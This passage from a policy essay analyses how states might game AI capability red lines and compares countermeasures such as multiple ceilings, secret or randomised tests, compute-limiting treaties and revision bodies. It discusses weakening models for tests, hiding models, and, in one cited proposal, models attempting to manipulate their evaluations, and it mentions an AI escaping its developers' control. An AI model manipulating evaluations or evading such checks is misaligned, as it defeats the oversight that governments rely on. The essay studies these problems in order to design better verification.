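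The results would not last long either. The rock under Semipalatinsk does not change from decade to decade, so one good measurement there improved the estimates for every earlier test. AI models and the software around them change every few months, so testers would have to repeat the exercise each time. The superpowers first measured an explosion together 14 years after signing their treaty, while OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release.

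## What gaming does to bargaining between states

A target state can develop skills the metric doesn't measure, manipulate a test or prolong a dispute over the result. Each tactic lets it grow stronger without giving its rival a clear occasion to strike. States have taken land from one another in much the same way, often enough that political scientists study which red lines encourage it.

### Advancing without attacking

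In a doctoral thesis on red lines, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) describes international crises as a search for gaps in those lines. One state wants to take something, and the other draws red lines to stop it. The first state then takes as much as it can without openly crossing a line or firing on the other side. Most accounts of crises instead describe a contest of nerve, in which each side tries to convince the other that it is willing to fight.

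A gain of this kind is called a fait accompli. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, explains the term with an armed robber who meets a wealthy man holding his wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take the wallet, or threaten to shoot unless he hands it over. In a fait accompli, he grabs the wallet and bets that the man won't attack him to get it back. Russia took Crimea this way in 2014. A state can do this without first making a believable threat, but it succeeds only if its rival decides that the loss isn't worth a fight.

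In the Berlin blockade of 1948, one of the thesis's two case studies, each side left the other to decide whether to use force. Soviet forces closed the roads and railways into West Berlin, which left the Western powers to give up the city or fight their way in. They flew supplies over the blockade instead, so the Soviets had to decide whether to shoot at unarmed planes.

Altman argues that a red line is especially vulnerable if it is arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete. Altman and Miller later applied this list of weaknesses to nuclear programmes. The table illustrates each one, with the earlier limit of 60 tasks out of 100 on a hacking test as the AI case.

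| Weakness | Meaning | Nuclear illustration | Limit of 60 hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Nothing sets the line apart from points close to it | A ceiling of 300 kg of enriched uranium, when 310 would be much the same | The 61st task is no more dangerous than the 60th |
| Imprecise | Nobody can say exactly which acts cross it | Israel's promise not to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East | The rule doesn't specify the software or the number of attempts |
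| Unverifiable | The declaring state cannot tell whether the target has crossed it | A reactor that Syria built in secret | A second laboratory stays hidden |
| Incomplete | The target can reach the same end by another route | Controls on plutonium that neglect uranium | The model gets better at planning long operations |

In 1968 Israel's ambassador in Washington suggested to American officials that a nuclear weapon had not been "introduced" if nobody had tested or announced it. A numerical threshold removes most of that ambiguity but makes a red line more arbitrary. Police can enforce an arbitrary speed limit because issuing a fine is easy. A government that has threatened missile strikes would find it much harder to act when an AI system completes one task more than the limit allows, and its rival knows that.

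The rival might therefore use salami slicing, which *Salami Tactics* (2021) defines as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis. The tactic seems rare with land, since Altman and Miller found only a few cases since 1918 of one state repeatedly slicing territory from another in peacetime. Limits on AI may be more vulnerable to it, because laboratories improve their models every few months whether or not anyone is trying to evade a limit.

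The most likely weakness of a single metric is that it is incomplete, and making it more precise does not fix this. For example, the Carnegie Endowment (2012), a think tank, criticised the Obama administration for singling out uranium enrichment above 90% as the decisive sign of an Iranian weapons programme. Officials had named no other sign, so Iran could conclude that they would tolerate work on designing and testing a warhead.

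Netanyahu drew his line in the same year, at enough medium-enriched uranium for one bomb. Lebovic points out that adding centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, was at least as dangerous as adding to this stock, because enough centrifuges could eventually supply a large arsenal. Iran kept its enriched uranium below a threshold even before it agreed to formal limits in late 2013. Over a dozen years of negotiations, it also increased its centrifuges from a couple of hundred to almost 20,000. Much of that growth came before Netanyahu's speech, so his line didn't cause it, but the line didn't cover centrifuges either.

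### How far land resembles AI

To test the theory, Altman collected every case since 1918 in which a state seized part of another's territory by fait accompli. He excluded attempts to conquer a whole country and land that a state handed over under threat. Altman's *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017) counts 112 such land grabs up to 2016. In the thesis, two-thirds of all land grabs targeted one of two kinds of grey area: islands that lie awkwardly between two countries, or borders whose course is ambiguous.

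That is a high proportion, given how little of the world's land fits either description. But an ambiguous border also gives both countries a claim to the land, which would attract seizures even if red lines made no difference. Altman also finds that land grabs in grey areas were more likely to succeed without provoking a war, which competing claims don't explain as directly. Islands are the extreme case. Of 36 island seizures since 1918, Altman counts one that led to war, Argentina's occupation of the Falklands in 1982.

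Rivals are unlikely to be as forgiving about AI. Most of the territorial cases involve small islands or rugged, thinly populated land, as War on the Rocks observes. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) finds that states increasingly chose targets with few inhabitants and no garrison. Victims often gave way because they had little to lose. A state that expects a rival's AI to leave it permanently defenceless has much more reason to resist. Dan Altman also says that a fait accompli is viable only when its aims are limited.

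AI companies also have different motives from states that seize territory. Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 and traces many of them to national image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). An AI company mostly improves its models to sell them, and may end up in a gap in the red line that nobody in its government was looking for. Everyone could see who held the Falklands, but a state that declares an AI red line may not know that a rival has advanced. It also can't demand the return of a training method the way Britain could demand the return of an island.

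The history of territorial disputes supports the claim that states look for gaps in red lines and prefer those where retaliation is hard to justify. It is little help in estimating how often a rival would tolerate an AI advance.

### MAIM's red line against the checklist

MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence. The first is that the target cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line, which rules out what Altman and Miller call an incomplete line. Four of the others concern the threat. The declaring state must be able and willing to carry it out, the harm must outweigh what the target would gain, and the target must take such harms and gains into account when it decides what to do.

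MAIM's main red line, fully autonomous AI research, could pass the first test if a state had to go through that stage to build superintelligence, but it comes late. MIRI compares the gap between permitted work and a decisive advantage to the "breakout" time of a nuclear programme. Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, estimated that Iran would need about a month to make enough uranium for a bomb and another year or two to build a missile-ready weapon. For AI, MIRI fears that the progression from software that writes programs unaided to a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal could be too quick for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks, by contrast, expects the automated stage to take months and to be visible from outside.

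An earlier line would leave more time, but AI capabilities tend to improve together. A company that trains a model to be the best at programming will probably also get one that is better at AI research. A line that reliably caught the improvement in AI research would also forbid the programming model, which MAIM is supposed to allow. If all AI progress raises the metric, a state can't get around the line, but it also can't do much ordinary AI work without crossing it.

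Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because the threat isn't credible until the declaring state can see whether its rival has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to see that. As MIRI sees it, the way out would be to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but states have good reason to resist such blackmail.

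Without inspections, a government would have to judge a rival's AI progress by what it can see from a distance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and datacentres are unreliable signs of that progress. A country that stockpiles chips might be preparing a national cloud service. Another might find a much better method with the chips it has, as DeepSeek did with R1, which surprised senior officials in two American administrations. Misreading the stockpile could lead to an unnecessary attack, and missing the new method could lead to no response at all. A target state would also have good reason to spread false information that makes it look less advanced than it is.

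Besides questioning the red line, MIRI doubts that the threat of sabotage is effective. The Stuxnet worm, the best-known case of sabotage by software, probably reached only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have damaged. In the war games that MIRI cites, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. These were only a handful of exercises with invented rules. But if sabotage only delays a project, a state deciding whether to cross the line has to weigh a possible delay from sabotage against the certain delay of obeying.

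### What a low reading is worth

Gaming also changes what the declaring state can learn from the metric, including about states that never game it. In a hypothetical world with 100 AI programmes, 20 are dangerous. Before anyone draws a red line, the metric is quite informative. Only 2 of the 20 dangerous programmes have low readings, compared with 72 of the 80 harmless ones, so just 2.7% of programmes with low readings (2 of 74) are dangerous.

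A declaring state then draws a red line between the low and high readings. Nine more dangerous programmes use any of the methods already described to get low readings, but remain just as dangerous.

| Reading | Dangerous | Harmless | Risk that a programme is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, before the line | 2 | 72 | 2.7% |
| Low, after the line | 11 | 72 | 13% |
| High, before the line | 18 | 8 | 69% |
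| High, after the line | 9 | 8 | 53% |

A programme below the line is now almost five times as likely to be dangerous as before. The number of programmes above the line has fallen from 26 to 17, which a government could easily mistake for success. If 16 dangerous programmes had moved below the line instead of 9, 20% of the programmes on each side would be dangerous, and knowing which side a programme was on would not help a government judge whether it was dangerous.

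Whether a government should attack a programme that has a 13% chance of being dangerous depends on how much worse it thinks it is to spare a dangerous programme than to attack a harmless one. Suppose it thinks sparing a dangerous one is ten times as bad. Attacking is then the better choice once the risk passes one in eleven, or about 9%, because a harmless target is less than ten times as likely as a dangerous one. At a 2.7% risk, this government would leave programmes with low readings alone. At 13%, by its own reckoning, it should attack all 83 of them, even though 72 are harmless. The calculation leaves out retaliation, which would make the government hesitate.

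A more cautious government might stop enforcing the line. If it wanted to be two-thirds certain before launching a strike, a high reading used to be enough because it gave 69% certainty, but now it gives only 53%. The same nine programmes that can push a frightened state towards striking early can therefore also push a cautious one towards ignoring violations.

States whose harmless programmes have high readings would also want to get them below the line. If four of the eight such programmes got below it, the risk above the line would return to 69%, while the risk below it would barely change, at 12.6%. The lasting damage is mostly to the low readings, which are supposed to keep a target state safe.

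This weakens the assurance on which deterrence depends. If the declaring state no longer trusts low readings, a target state that stays below the line gives up the same capability for less safety, so it has less reason to stay there. This is true even if the target state has not gamed the metric, and even if no one has, as long as the declaring state believes that nine programmes did.

AI Frontiers describes a spiral of fear in which each state expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so has a motive to attack first. A state could stop the spiral by showing its rival a low capability reading that the rival trusts.

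Iran's case shows that staying just short of a weapon may offer little protection. By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, according to Brewer and Miller, against the 90% that weapons usually need. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) explains that such a position may deter enemies who fear a quick dash for the bomb, but may also invite a preventive attack. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, though Iran was not known to have built a weapon. Iran had gone far beyond the limits it accepted in 2015, after the United States abandoned that agreement. Still, other governments could reasonably conclude that stopping short of a weapon does not guarantee safety from attack.

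Delay also hurts the declaring state. Altman has since argued that a violation gives that state a brief opening, because the violator fears punishment and may offer concessions to avoid it. In 2013 Obama did not bomb Syria for using chemical weapons, and Syria agreed to give up its declared stockpile. An argument over whether a benchmark had faulty questions could easily outlast that fear, because the target state would grow used to having crossed the line before experts agreed that its model had done so.

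### Bargaining over what to measure

If a limit applies to both sides, each will want to cap what the other does best. Suppose two states have equal strategic capability, again calculated as the square root of xy. State A has 80 units of x and 20 of y, and State B has the reverse, so each has a capability of 40. A shared limit of 40 on x cuts A's capability to 28.3 until it can build up y, and leaves B's unchanged. A limit of 40 on y would instead cut B's capability to 28.3 until it can build up x, and leave A's unchanged. Either limit sets the same number for both states, so each state can defend the one it prefers as fair.

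The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere for everyone. Lebovic writes that American critics argued Moscow could order its scientists to stay ready to resume testing, while American scientists would leave for more interesting work. The SALT negotiators faced the same problem with launchers and warheads.

The United States has better AI chips and more of them, so a shared cap on training compute would constrain American companies first. China would have reason to favor such a cap, especially since its laboratories have spent years learning to get more from fewer chips. The United States might instead propose a ceiling on the test scores of models that anyone can download, where Chinese companies lead. Each could present its proposal as a safety measure, and each might be right, which makes it hard to tell an honest proposal from a self-serving one.

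Where a state wants the line also depends on what it can attack. According to Lebovic, this explains part of the quarrel between Israel and the United States over Iran. Israel lacked America's heaviest bunker-busting bombs and its refuelling aircraft, so it wanted to act before Iran moved its programme beyond Israel's reach, while the United States could wait. Likewise, an AI power that could destroy a large datacentre but could not find stolen copies of a model would want a line on training, even if the danger came later, when someone used the model.

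Some governments therefore prefer not to commit to a stated limit. Lebovic notes that such a limit shows the target how close it can safely come and may force the declaring state to act just to protect its reputation. Vagueness avoids both problems but does not provide the assurance that a number was meant to give.

### Whether the quarrel is about intentions

Lebovic objects more broadly that such disputes are rarely about the numbers, and he applies this well beyond the American quarrel over missile counts. The metrics lost their importance once Moscow had accepted on-site inspections in 1987 and deep cuts in 1991, although the structure of the Soviet nuclear force had changed little.

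He finds the same pattern with nuclear newcomers. Japan and South Korea have more advanced nuclear industries than Iran and would look more threatening by several measures, but the United States worries about Iran because of what it expects Iran to do. On this view, a better AI metric would settle few disputes between governments that distrust each other.

This argument has considerable merit, but the Soviet case also counts against it. Americans changed their minds about Soviet intentions partly because Moscow accepted limits and let inspectors check them. An agreed number lets a state show restraint by giving something up, and without one its rival has to rely on speeches and spies. Beliefs about intentions can also be badly wrong. Before the 2003 invasion, American intelligence agencies assumed that Iraq had kept its forbidden weapons, and Lebovic notes that this assumption shaped how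 they read the evidence.

AI differs from missiles in a more basic way, because a state with no hostile plans could still cause a disaster. One outcome MIRI lists is a careless project that loses control of its AI and kills everyone. Because Japan is an ally, its nuclear industry doesn't alarm Washington, but the alliance would be no protection if a Japanese laboratory were about to lose control of a dangerous AI system. For this kind of danger, a model's capabilities matter even when its owner is friendly, so a dispute over how to measure them can really be about measurement.

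Judgements about the other side would still matter, but they would concern its competence and caution, including whether its engineers would notice a problem and whether its government would let them stop, which capability scores don't measure. A government that feared an accident would also have reason to want accurate measurements of its own models, which gives rivals a common interest that they lacked over the size of Soviet bombs. But it could make those measurements in private and show its rival different results.

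The two fears also call for different responses. Sabotage may make sense against a rival that means to attack, but it could make matters worse if the rival might lose control of its own system. Engineers whose training runs keep failing for unexplained reasons would find it harder to tell whether an enemy was interfering or the model had begun to misbehave.

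## Designs that are harder to game, and what they cost

A government that expects a rival to game its red line can measure more skills, hide the test questions, forbid an activity instead of a score, limit the chips and research that AI depends on, or let a committee revise the rule as AI changes. Writers on AI policy have proposed versions of all of these designs, mostly for regulating companies. Between states, each design stops some kinds of gaming but has a drawback, often the loss of the clarity that made a single number attractive.

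### Several ceilings instead of one

The obvious way to fix a metric that misses something is to add more metrics. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are well behind the best, has two lists of benchmarks, one for general abilities such as mathematics and programming and one for skills that could be dangerous, including biology laboratory work and finding flaws in software. The company sets a maximum score for each benchmark, and these scores should be well below those of the best models of early 2024. If a model reaches any maximum, or if the company has specially trained it on chemical or biological data, the company must test it much more thoroughly and add whatever safeguards the results show are needed.

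Used as a red line, this "any-of" rule makes it harder to advance in unmeasured areas. In the earlier example, a state had 100 units to divide between x and y. With x limited to 30, it put 70 into y and lost only 8% of its capability. If both are limited to 30, its capability falls to 30, a loss of 40%. The state could still look for a third skill that nobody had listed, so the rule depends on how complete the list is. The condition about biological data helps because it covers a way of building a dangerous model that the benchmarks might not detect.

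The main drawback of using several tests is false alarms. Scores vary by chance, so a harmless model will sometimes score above a ceiling. If this happens 2% of the time on each test, the chance that a harmless model passes ten independent tests is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so about 18% of harmless models would set off at least one alarm. A state that submits four such models a year would face a false accusation in more than half of all years.

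The declaring state could bring the overall rate back to 2% by raising the ceilings until each test gives a false alarm only 0.2% of the time. If scores vary with a standard deviation of four points, every ceiling has to go up by about three points, and the target state can use the extra room. The 18% also assumes that the errors are independent. If one generous piece of testing software pushed up all ten scores together, the overall rate would be closer to 2%. (The common factor behind AI scores doesn't settle this, because it concerns the models' abilities and not the testers' mistakes.)

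Frequent alarms are tolerable under METR's template because an alarm leads to more testing, but they would not be tolerable for a state that treated the first high score as grounds for sabotage.

Averaging the ten scores would reduce the noise, from a standard deviation of four points for each score to about 1.3 for the average. But an average lets a state offset a high score on one skill with lower scores on others. With a limit of 60 on the average, a model could score 100 on hacking and 55 on the other nine tests, for an average of 59.5. That makes an average a bad rule if hacking ability is dangerous by itself, but a better one if the danger comes from many skills together, since ten separate ceilings of 60 would allow a model that scored 59 on everything.

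Somebody also has to choose the weights in a composite. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, suggest expected harm as a common unit for AI misuse. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success. They do this with and without AI and add up the differences. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $50 million a year. A model that doubled the success rate would add $50 million.

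This is less arbitrary than giving every benchmark equal weight, but the inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support any number. Their method also treats a public release as more dangerous than restricted access, but a declaring state may be most afraid of a model that only its rival's army can use.

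Experts on AI policy generally dislike single thresholds. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 of them to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A single training-compute threshold averaged −0.53. Respondents mostly wanted different thresholds for different purposes, such as one that prompts a closer look and another that stops a model's release. They answered in autumn 2024 and had domestic rules in mind as much as treaties, but using separate thresholds for these purposes also makes sense between states.

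*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) applies a similar idea to Washington and Beijing. Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants the two governments to agree on early warning signs, including rapid growth in the research that AI does on its own, unusual increases in computing power, and models' attempts to manipulate their evaluations. If the signs showed that danger was outpacing safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified work. The proposal has no numbers yet. It also requires judging whether safeguards are keeping up, which the two governments could dispute even if they agreed on every warning sign.

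Adding tests does little against the other forms of gaming. A state can submit a model weakened for ten tests as well as for one, and each added test gives it another set of questions to dispute.

### Secret questions and tests chosen by lot

Schools discourage teaching to the test by keeping the exam questions secret. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended the same for civil service exams in 1830, reasoning that candidates who didn't know the questions would have to study everything. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when this kind of secrecy is a good idea.

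Ederer and colleagues extend Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with two tasks. The employer wants both done, but some workers find the first task easier and others the second, and only the worker knows which. If the pay formula is public and simple, the worker concentrates too much on the easier task. They prove that no choice of such formulas will get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks.

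The employer can do better by having two pay formulas and tossing a coin to choose between them after the work is finished. In the simplest version, the coin decides which task earns a dollar per unit. A worker who does ten units of one task gets $10 or nothing, while one who does five of each gets $5 either way. The average is the same, so a worker who dislikes risk will lean towards the even split. Some risk remains, though, and the employer has to pay more to make up for it. Keeping the worker unsure of the formula is therefore most useful when the worker strongly dislikes risk, only slightly prefers one task, and works for someone who badly needs both. If the worker hardly minds risk, it is better to announce the formula in advance.

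A red line reverses the incentive, since the state being tested wants low scores, but the same logic should apply. Suppose there are limits on ten skills, and inspectors pick three at random to test after the state has submitted its model. A state that has exceeded one limit has a 30% chance of being caught in each round and a 76% chance over four rounds. That would probably be enough to deter a government that could lose its datacentres. Running three tests instead of all ten also costs less and cuts the false-alarm rate from 18% to 6%.

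Secrecy seems to conflict with deterrence, because a state can't obey a line it doesn't know. The conflict is smaller if the declaring state publishes the ten skills, their limits and the testing conditions, and hides only the tasks and the result of the draw. The target state could then write its own practice tests, but it would still have to leave a margin. If the real score differs from the practice score with a standard deviation of five points, a state that wants to be 98% sure of staying under 60 has to aim for about 50. It gives up those ten points of capability because of the secrecy, and it may demand something in return.

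Who controls the draw matters more between states than in a firm. Ederer and colleagues also consider an employer who picks the formula after seeing the results instead of flipping a coin. In their model this works at least as well, because a worker who neglects one task can expect the employer to pay mainly for that one. A declaring state with the same freedom could pick whichever test its rival would fail. The rival would then have little reason to comply, so neither government should be able to influence the draw.

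Secret questions don't stop a state from hiding its best model or running it badly, and they worsen arguments about authority, as with CAISI's unpublished programming test. Rotating the questions reduces those arguments, because testers can publish each set after using it. But each new set may be harder or easier than the last, so testers would have to try the old and new questions on the same models before they could say that a score of 60 still meant the same thing.

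### Forbidding an activity

A declaring state can also word its red line to cover every route to what it forbids. Hendrycks and Khoja defend this approach for their main red line, fully autonomous AI research. They regard a precise threshold as only one way to shape a rival's sense of risk, along with deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks. For example, American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

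Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that laws often use loose terms such as "reasonable" and still restrain people. They describe tax law as one of the few areas that avoids such terms, and say this makes it unusually fragile. Someone who knows the exact rule can arrange a transaction to fall just outside it.

Ederer and colleagues cite the legal scholar David Weisbach, who argued in 2000 that vagueness can reduce the gaming of tax rules. American tax law already uses some vague standards. It lets a business deduct expenses that are "ordinary and necessary", and courts can disregard a transaction that has no real purpose besides saving tax. These standards work because a judge decides afterwards what they mean, and both sides have to accept the ruling. No judge can settle a dispute between two states over whether AI research has become "fully autonomous" in this way.

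The power grid is also weak evidence that a vague threat works. Foreign hackers have broken into American networks many times without causing a blackout, so the threat may deter the worst attacks but leave rivals free to take a wide range of less serious actions. Improving AI gradually would be one of them.

What a declaring state leaves vague also matters. Altman studied the eleven red lines of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis and found that governments often combined a clear demand with an unclear consequence. In September of that year, President Kennedy named the kinds of Soviet weapons and bases he would not accept in Cuba, but said only that "the gravest issues would arise" when describing the penalty. Altman also cites data on economic sanctions, in which about 74% of threats specified what the target had to do but only 47% specified the punishment. Threats with a specific demand succeeded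 more often than those without one.

Hendrycks and Khoja recommend nearly the reverse. They would explain the steps of escalation in advance and accept some vagueness about the line. But Altman's combination has an advantage when the limit is a number. A government that has promised missile strikes if a model completes 61 tasks must either carry out an absurd threat or back down. If it has promised only an unspecified response, it can protest over 61 tasks and do something much harsher over 90. But the target state may bet that it will face only a protest. Clear demands can also come too late, as Kennedy's did when Moscow had already decided to send the missiles.

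For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, including staff at the leading companies. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but participants were divided on whether red lines would help. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it's meant to prevent. For example, a benchmark score is easy to check but may have little to do with an intelligence explosion. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger, but nobody knows how to measure it, and one participant noted that even ordinary software for optimising code might count.

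A former employee of a leading company described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Five participants clearly preferred transparency rules, such as compulsory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the proportions are a poor guide to the profession. The participants' reasoning is still useful because they would have to tell a government whether its line had been crossed.

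A group of Western and Chinese researchers has tried to define automated AI research more exactly in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025). By their definition, AI agents have automated most of a laboratory's research and engineering once removing them would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the human researchers and engineers. A second threshold concerns AI that could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills.

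The first definition is clear, but no company will dismiss half its staff to test it. An inspector would have to rely on the company's estimate, or on indirect signs such as the share of code AI writes. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", which seems the right use for them.

Another option is to measure the effect of automated research. Anterola and colleagues propose establishing the normal rate of AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend. A laboratory can't avoid this by automating its work in an unexpected way, because the test measures faster progress whatever its cause. But the laboratory can still hide its progress by withholding its best models. The measurement is also still crude, as the wide spread in METR's estimates for Anthropic showed.

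Another design pairs each description of a dangerous capability with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. Karnofsky (2024) proposes this in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* because companies' vague descriptions leave a lot of room for interpretation once models can pass the easy tests. For biological weapons, the test might be whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to help with a real weapon, but no harder practical test would be left to show this, so Karnofsky would assume it could help. Tests that are easier to run can cover steps that the hard one requires, and failing them is evidence that a model is safe, provided the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed.

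### Limiting chips, training and research

The designs so far all try to judge what a finished model or a laboratory can do. A treaty could instead limit the inputs to AI development, early enough that nobody has to make that judgment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, sets out such a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The limits would bind every member, unlike a line that one state draws for another, but the treaty relies on the same threats. Members could respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and then by disrupting the project.

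| Limit in the draft treaty | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | No new training run may exceed this |
| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of an existing model may exceed this |
| 10^22 FLOP | Runs above this need approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent | Larger clusters must be in monitored facilities |

The chip limit helps enforce the other limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster small enough to be legal would therefore be too slow for a forbidden training run.

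The draft treaty also anticipates several tricks that companies and states have used to get around other limits. The separate cap on further training stops a laboratory from simply continuing to train an old model. The cluster limit counts memory as well as speed, so a chip like the H20, which has a slow processor but plenty of memory, gets no special advantage. A laboratory can't lower its total by using shorter numbers, because the treaty counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The treaty treats any unauthorised work above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a violator can't argue that it had a peaceful purpose.

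None of this would last without the restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. The hidden cluster that needed four years would need about five months if it started two years later. Sudden discoveries are also a worry, since the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, may by itself have delivered roughly two years of progress.

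The treaty would therefore forbid research that advances general AI or makes the treaty harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Restricting research alone wouldn't work either, because a laboratory could run its existing methods on far more chips.

Research is much harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues would use interviews, whistleblowers and spies, and they find it somewhat reassuring that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. That argument was stronger in 2025, but AI now does a growing part of the research at the leading companies, so the number of human experts is a weaker guide to how much research a country can do.

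The same change affects the treaty's approach to existing models, which it would let people keep using. Scher and colleagues concede that if a model can already do great harm or automate AI research, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train it, which would require more invasive measures. The draft treaty's definition of the methods used to create advanced models excludes anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as better prompts. A state could therefore work on improving the software around its existing models, one of the routes to greater capability that training-compute thresholds have never covered.

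This design has by far the most serious drawbacks of any here. Scher and colleagues list the loss of useful AI, losses for industry and financial markets, the risk that inspections leak secrets, and the end of the American lead. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, though they think superintelligence in a few people's hands would be worse. They admit the political will doesn't exist. A government that doubts superintelligence is coming would be accepting all these drawbacks to prevent something it doesn't expect.

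### A body that can revise the line

Every number in an AI treaty will become outdated, probably soon. A compute limit has to fall as methods improve, and a test that the best models all pass needs replacing. Several researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues thought fixed lines were too rigid, and one expected any threshold set today to look "pretty silly" later.

Scher and colleagues would let a Coalition Technical Body revise the limits and the list of approved techniques. An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would oversee the body, and either country could veto the body's decisions. Revisions would then not require a new treaty each time. With a similar arrangement, the naval powers might have acted sooner on heavy cruisers, and the nuclear superpowers on warheads.

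The danger is that the body may move the line. A target state that has stopped just below it needs to know that it will be in the same place next year. If the body lowers the line, a datacentre that was legal in March could be a target in April, and the state may conclude that it gains nothing from restraint. It will be especially suspicious if the change affects a field in which it has just overtaken its rival.

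A company that sets its own limits can also weaken or remove them. Anterola and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy named cyberattacks as a danger but left the exact threshold for later. The February 2026 version dropped the category without setting a threshold, although Anthropic kept testing for cyberattack skills. The company may have had good reasons for the change. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey strongly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone, with an average score of −1.43, and they leaned against having governments set them alone.

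A veto protects both states from unwelcome changes, but it may also prevent useful ones. Washington or Beijing can block a new test that would expose a weakness in its own position, and the red line then stays where it was while AI advances. Without the veto, though, neither government would be likely to join.

The states could remove some of this tension by agreeing in advance how the line may move. They could put a formula in the treaty, such as a yearly reduction tied to measured progress in training methods, and limit the body to applying it. They could also promise that a model stays legal if it was legal when it was trained. METR's template has a simple version of such a procedure for companies. A committee must approve each change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company publishes the change with a record of earlier versions.

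States would want much more than two weeks' notice, since they can't redesign a national AI programme that fast. But methods improve threefold a year, so with six months' notice a laboratory could get about 1.7 times as much from the same compute. Old models that stay legal are also a loophole, particularly if someone can improve them cheaply after training.

### Which designs work together

| Design | Gaming it makes harder | Gaming it leaves open | Main cost |
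|---|---|---|---|
| Several ceilings | Shifting effort to a skill the single metric missed | Weakened models, skills not on the list, disputes over each test | False alarms |
| Secret or random tests | Preparing a model for particular questions | Hidden models, poor testing conditions, disputes over who is neutral | A wider safety margin for the target state |
| Forbidden activity | Finding another route to the same result | Gradual advances, disputes over meaning | A weaker assurance that obeying brings safety |
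| Limits on chips, training and research | Building a stronger model out of sight of any test | Better use of existing models, secret research | Lost benefits of AI, intrusive monitoring |
| Revision body | Exploiting a metric that has gone out of date | Lobbying, vetoes and delay | Fear that the line will move |

Several ceilings and secret questions work well together, as long as the skills and the limits are public. The treaty can also describe a forbidden activity, if it gives the tests and the description separate jobs. Test results would decide when inspectors visit, and the inspectors' findings about the activity would decide whether anyone is punished. Suppose ten tests wrongly flag 18% of harmless models, and inspectors then wrongly condemn one in twenty of those. Fewer than 1% of harmless models would lead to punishment. However, the rival has to let the inspectors in, and a real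 violation can go undetected at either stage.

The same pieces work badly if the treaty doesn't say which takes precedence. If it forbids autonomous research and also lists ten ceilings, a state that has automated its research but stayed under all ten will claim to have complied. Its rival will cite the ban on autonomous research, and the two will again be arguing over the treaty's wording.

Methods improve quickly, so limits on inputs almost require a body that can revise them, and Scher and colleagues combine the two for that reason. Capability tests would be a useful addition to their treaty. If a model trained within the limits did far better than expected, that would suggest somebody had discovered a new method, and the body would have grounds to tighten the rules before others found it too.

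A secret test should not be combined with a body that can change the limit whenever it likes. The target state would know neither the questions nor next year's limit, and its rival might control both. This design would be very hard to game, but a state that has no way of knowing how to stay within the limit has little reason to try.
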